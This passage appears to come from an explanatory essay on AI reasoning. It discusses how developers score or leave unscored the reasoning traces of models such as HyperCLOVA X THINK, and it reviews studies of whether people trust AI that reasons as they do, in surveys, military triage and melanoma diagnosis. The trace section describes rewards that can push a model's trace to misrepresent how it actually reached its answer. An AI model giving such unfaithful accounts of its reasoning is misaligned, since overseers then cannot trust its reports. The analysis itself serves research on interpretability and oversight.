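This loss is unsurprising, because a model that has to satisfy a weaker checker can't rely on valid steps that the checker doesn't follow. For the disease question, the model might have to count cases among 1,000 people instead of applying Bayes' theorem in one line, which gives the same answer. But on a harder problem, the only method the checker understands may be long and easy to get wrong.

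A developer has little reason to give up accuracy to make a model's mistakes visible if a program can check the final answer. But when a person has to decide whether to act on the answer, a slightly less accurate model whose mistakes can be seen may be safer.

### Which parts of the output developers score

Developers have to decide whether to apply any human judgement to the reasoning trace. DeepSeek-R1's developers shaped the trace by training the model on readable examples and adding a reward for keeping to one language.

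The South Korean company NAVER used a mixture of approaches for its reasoning model, described in *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025). The model writes a free-form trace followed by a concise response. Two of its training stages treated the trace differently:

- Verifiable rewards: besides the reward for a correct answer, the model earned more for following format rules and for writing in the language of the prompt, and it lost reward for running too long. NAVER included the language reward partly to make the model reason in the intended language.
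- Human feedback: a reward model learned from pairwise preferences, some from expert raters and some inferred from the scores of other models. It scored only the response, which NAVER says leaves the model free to develop its own way of reasoning.

Between these stages, NAVER also trained the model to keep its reasoning within a stated number of tokens. So people's preferences never applied directly to the trace, but automatic rewards affected its language and length.

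NAVER found that running the human-feedback stage after the verifiable-reward stage slightly weakened the model's reasoning, even though nobody was scoring the trace. It solved this by mixing human-feedback and verifiable-reward examples in each batch. Human preferences still affect an unscored trace, because training that favours certain responses also favours the traces that tend to produce them.

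OpenAI stated in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that its automated graders also do not see the reasoning trace during reinforcement learning.

### Readable traces and faithful traces

The general reason for this restraint is that rewarding a trace for its appearance can make it less faithful. But if the trace isn't rewarded, nothing in training requires it to be readable, and a trace that switches languages or leaves out half its steps is hard for a person to follow.

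Some rewards are more likely than others to make a reasoning trace misrepresent how the model got its answer. A reward for writing in English applies equally to a trace that counts cases among 1,000 people and one that just recalls the familiar 2%, so it makes either easier to read without favouring one account. A reward for convincing people favours the more persuasive account, whether or not the model relied on it. A limit on length is in between, since it can remove steps the model used as well as ones it didn't.

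Process feedback is hard to place on this scale. If raters mark steps only as true or false, their marks depend mostly on content, and Lightman and colleagues expected this to make reasoning easier to interpret. But Hosking and colleagues found that tone affects even judgements of fact, so raters would probably reward some steps that merely sound right. The risk is greater for open-ended tasks, where raters can't recompute a step and developers can't check it automatically.

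Developers can avoid part of the conflict by using judgements of the trace only for evaluation. Raters could mark the steps of a finished model, as they did for Uesato and colleagues, without those marks ever becoming a reward. Developers could then measure how often the reasoning looks wrong to people, without training the model to please the raters. But the model wouldn't learn from the marks, so this method can reveal that a model doesn't reason as people would like but can't correct it.

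NAVER's split between trace and response is another compromise, because the response can be polished for readers while the trace stays rough. However, the response may then explain the answer clearly but give different reasons from those in the trace. A rater who sees only the response and approves of its explanation would have to read the trace to find out whether the model considered the same things in reaching its answer.

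## Surveys and trust studies: do people want AI that reasons as they do?

Some people may care only whether an AI system's answer is right, while others may refuse to hand a decision to a system that weighs things differently from them. When Keswani and colleagues wrote *Position*, they knew of no earlier work that had asked people directly whether they want AI to think as they do, so they ran a survey.

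### Three imaginary kinds of AI

The researchers recruited 150 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They excluded eight who finished unusually quickly or slowly. Participants read about three kinds of AI:

- Process-Hidden AI can't accurately explain how it reached its output.
- Machine-Reasoning AI explains its reasoning accurately, but the reasoning can feel foreign and is very different from the participant's own.
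- Human-Reasoning AI also explains its reasoning accurately, and the reasoning mirrors how a thoughtful, informed person would approach the problem.

Participants had to assume that all three kinds of AI were equally accurate. 86.6% said they could imagine at least one situation in which they would prefer Human-Reasoning AI, but the researchers didn't ask the same question about the other two kinds.

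For each of 16 uses, participants then chose a kind of AI or said they had no preference. For five of the uses, a statistically significant majority chose Human-Reasoning AI.

| Preference | Uses |
|---|---|
| Majority for Human-Reasoning AI | Five uses, including advice on a moral dilemma, medical allocation, bail and military targeting |
| Machine-Reasoning AI | Fixing a software error, assessing investment risk, flagging suspicious card payments |
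| Process-Hidden AI | Predicting the weather, scheduling meetings |

Many people had no preference about weather forecasts and meetings. The uses in the first row mostly involve choosing between values. In most of the other uses, someone can find out fairly soon whether the output was right.

### Cars and kidneys

The survey covered two life-and-death cases in more detail. In one, participants imagined buying a self-driving car that might have to choose whom to protect in an unavoidable accident. In the other, they imagined running a hospital that used AI to allocate kidneys when it was short of staff.

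Most people considered accuracy essential in both cases. Just over 25% considered it essential that the AI decide similarly to how they would with enough time and information, and about another 25% called this very desirable. More than half rated each of four other qualities as essential or very desirable: truthful explanations, easy-to-understand explanations, a way to adjust the AI's reasoning, and correction of errors or biases that the participant would be prone to.

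Keswani and colleagues argue that human-like reasoning matters most when the stakes are high. To test this, they asked participants how much each quality would increase their trust in low-stakes and high-stakes situations, and treated the answers as points on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Quality | Average increase from low to high stakes |
|---|---|
| Clear explanation | 0.80 |
| Corrects the user's likely errors and biases | 0.76 |
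| Accuracy and reliability | 0.65 |
| The user can adjust how it decides | 0.55 |
| Decides in a similar way to the user | 0.37 |

All five increases were statistically significant, but similarity had the smallest. Higher stakes raised the importance of a clear explanation about twice as much.

A ranking task gives better evidence that people care about the reasoning itself. For both cases, participants ranked six systems that matched their own decisions equally well. Their first choice was a Human-Reasoning AI that was easy to understand and that they could modify. Their second was the same AI without the ability to modify it, ahead of a Machine-Reasoning AI that was just as easy to understand and that they could modify. Participants therefore seemed to value familiar reasoning more than the ability to change unfamiliar reasoning.

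### How far the survey can be trusted

The wording may have favoured Human-Reasoning AI, because "thoughtful" and "informed" are more flattering than "foreign". The ranking task also described the Machine-Reasoning AI as using a process very different from the one participants "would want to use", which gave them a reason not to choose it.

Many participants also seem to have wanted an explanation rather than human-like reasoning. One wrote that they would "prefer to know the process it used to come to the conclusion", but Machine-Reasoning AI would also have explained its process. Others gave reasons for preferring familiar reasoning, such as having to explain a student's grades to parents.

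In the first part of the survey, Human-Reasoning AI resembled a thoughtful person, not necessarily the participant, so someone who distrusts her own judgement could choose it for that reason. In the bail question, the AI was deciding whether to release the participant, who could want to be judged by humanlike reasoning without wanting an assistant that reasons as she does.

The systems were also imaginary, and participants may not have believed that their accuracy was equal, since people might expect unfamiliar reasoning to fail in unusual cases. Because accuracy was fixed, the survey can't show how much accuracy people would give up for reasoning they recognise. Keswani and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and want further surveys in other countries and professions.

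### Medics who share an AI's priorities

Researchers have also tested whether people trust an AI more when its decisions reflect their own priorities. Much of this work is part of In the Moment, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The programme focuses on triage, deciding whom to treat first when there are too many casualties to treat at once. Experts often disagree about these decisions, which may have no right answer.

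Keswani and colleagues cite Summerville, de Visser and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, for the finding that both crowdworkers and military triage experts are more willing to trust and delegate to an AI that they think decides as they would. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, describe an experiment from the same programme with 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics:

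1. Each participant made decisions that revealed four priorities: their own safety, how far they favoured their own unit, whether a patient's responsibility for the situation mattered, and whether to search for more casualties or stay with current ones.
2. The researchers chose the AI settings that were most and least like the participant's priorities.
3. The participant saw decisions made with each setting, along with those of a baseline AI, and rated how much they trusted each decision-maker.

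Trust rose with similarity, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so similarity accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. When participants had to delegate to either the matched AI or the baseline, they chose the matched one 85% of the time, though a forced choice can turn a slight but consistent preference into a large majority.

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study of 263 civilians with no medical training. The AI's triage decisions either matched the participant's or didn't. Some participants saw explanations, some could click to see them, and some got none. A matching decision multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. For example, if half of people would give a high rating to an AI that disagreed with them, about 65% would give one to an AI that agreed. Leaving out explanations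 seemed to lower trust, but this could have been chance (p = 0.10). Explanations helped most when the AI agreed with the participant, so Smith and colleagues suggest that explanations reinforce trust rather than create it.

Both experiments measured similarity by comparing decisions, so a participant could trust an AI for making the same choices, whatever rule it used. The doctor's two rules in the earlier example would look equally trustworthy on every pair of patients where both led to the same choice.

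People may also trust anyone who shares their priorities, human or machine. The design of a British trial in October 2025 could help test this. Participants reviewed decisions by a "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was an AI, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, an announcement from Dstl, the UK's defence science laboratory. The announcement gives no results.

### Dermatologists and familiar explanations

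*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) compared reasons as well as decisions in skin cancer diagnosis. The researchers trained an AI on 3,611 images in which dermatologists had marked the features that supported each diagnosis. The AI looks for these features, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two that suggest the disease. It then names the features and outlines them on the image.

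In the study's three phases, 116 clinicians first diagnosed images alone and recorded their reasons, then saw the AI's diagnosis, and finally saw its diagnosis with the explanation. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy rates for melanomas and harmless moles.

| | No AI | AI diagnosis | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
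| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Explanations raised clinicians' trust in the AI's decisions by an average of 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%. Accuracy rose from 72.3% to 73.2%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. Everyone saw the explanations last, so familiarity with the AI may also have raised trust.

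Chanda and colleagues tested whether shared reasoning mattered by calculating how far each clinician's reasons overlapped with the AI's, from 0 for no shared features to 1 for identical lists. If a clinician named two features and the AI named three, with one in common, the overlap would be 2 × 1/(2 + 3) = 0.4. They included only cases where the clinician and the AI made the same diagnosis, so that agreement on the diagnosis couldn't explain the result.

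Across both diagnoses, the overlap between clinicians' reasons and the AI's had a correlation of 0.09 with trust. The correlation was 0.23 for melanomas and −0.10 for moles. Chanda and colleagues think the AI's usual explanation for moles, that the mark only resembled a melanoma, may have lowered clinicians' trust. These results are weak support for the idea that doctors trust an AI because it shares their reasons.

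The clinicians didn't share many reasons with one another either. The average overlap between two clinicians was 0.28, almost the same as between a clinician and the AI (0.27). An AI can therefore reason like a typical dermatologist and still show most dermatologists reasons they wouldn't have given themselves.

### Trust and warranted trust

Trust is warranted when people rely on a system in the cases where it is reliable. Clinicians in the dermatology study had some reason to rely on the AI, whose balanced accuracy was 81% on its test images, well above theirs without help. But they also needed to notice when it was wrong. Explanations didn't clearly help with this, and agreement with wrong diagnoses rose by almost 5 points, although that increase could have been due to chance. Some of the images the AI misdiagnosed may have been difficult for everyone.

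Clinicians also saw how confident the AI was, but their average trust was nearly identical for confident and uncertain diagnoses (6.95 and 6.96 out of 10). Trust varied far more with agreement. Across the two phases with AI, it averaged 7.55 when clinicians agreed with the AI's diagnosis and 4.80 when they didn't.

A later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had a better result. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, and explanations raised their balanced accuracy by 2.8 points compared with an AI that gave none. Neither study compared familiar explanations with equally clear but unfamiliar ones, so the gain may come from having any explanation.

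People could be more likely to misplace their trust in AI whose reasoning feels familiar. Chanda and colleagues cite research by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which people judged a machine to be more accurate and useful when it made errors like their own. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, warn that explanations matched to people's criteria can steer their decisions, especially when the explanations are inaccurate but plausible. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that AI systems should estimate when people trust them too much and respond.

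Triage is different because there may be no right answer to check against. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes a plan to score how well an AI's priorities match a person's, and to use that score to establish how much trust is appropriate. This makes sense for the medic who delegates. But if a medic favours casualties from her own unit, an AI that does the same would score highly, and the other casualties would have good reason to object.

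Ratings may also be a poor guide to behaviour. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk* reports that when people say they trust a system less, they don't consistently rely on it less.

### Is human-like reasoning worth pursuing?

Some critics, such as Korteling and colleagues (2021), quoted by Keswani and colleagues, hold that trust in AI should rest mainly on "its objective performance". *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* gives a formal version of this argument. Delegating every kind of problem to an AI requires almost perfect agreement with it on values, but delegating a particular kind can be the best choice despite serious disagreement if the AI is accurate enough or can do things the person can't.

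Suppose a doctor delegates 100 decisions about who gets a kidney. One AI shares her priorities but misjudges patients' life expectancy, which leads to the wrong choice in 20 cases. Another makes only five such errors, but gives dependants more weight than she would, which changes another eight choices. She would reject 20 of the first AI's choices and 13 of the second's, so if every wrong choice is equally bad, she is better off with the second AI even though it reasons less like her.

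Keswani and colleagues agree that accuracy is among the most important criteria and that many systems don't need human-like reasoning. But they argue that some people won't hand important decisions to an AI that reasons differently, however accurate it is, and so won't benefit from its accuracy. This argument is mainly about adoption, and people might change their minds if they saw that AI's results alongside those of a system that reasons as they do. In moral decisions, though, some people may also care whether an AI acts for what they consider the right reasons, and good results wouldn't show that it does.

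They also see no reason in principle why human-like reasoning must reduce accuracy. For example, the melanoma AI did about as well as a standard one trained without the dermatologists' features (81% against 80%), although the test was too small to rule out a modest loss. It also focused much less on the surrounding skin, where a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark can mislead an AI. Even so, Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that guiding an AI towards human explanations may stop it from finding patterns that people don't notice.

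That loss matters if people and AI are supposed to catch each other's mistakes. Keswani and colleagues cite work by Wilder and colleagues (2020) in which an AI's different approach improved a team's performance, but they also note contrary evidence in a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. Different mistakes help only if someone can tell whose answer to trust, and the committees in the previous section couldn't reliably judge that from confidence. Familiar reasoning might make an AI's mistakes easier to spot, but Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether people understand it better.

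An AI that copies human reasoning may also copy human bias. In the kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues, some participants wanted AI because they didn't trust themselves. They suspected, for example, that being parents made them favour patients with children, and they hoped an AI would be more objective.

*Position* proposes aiming for the reasoning people endorse instead of the reasoning they use, which answers this objection in principle. This also fits the survey, where most participants wanted an AI to correct their errors. But the triage experiments matched AI to the decisions people made, so they don't show whether people would trust an AI that followed their better judgement over their first reaction. The parents in the interviews might want an AI to ignore whether patients have dependants and still distrust it when it passes over a patient with young children.
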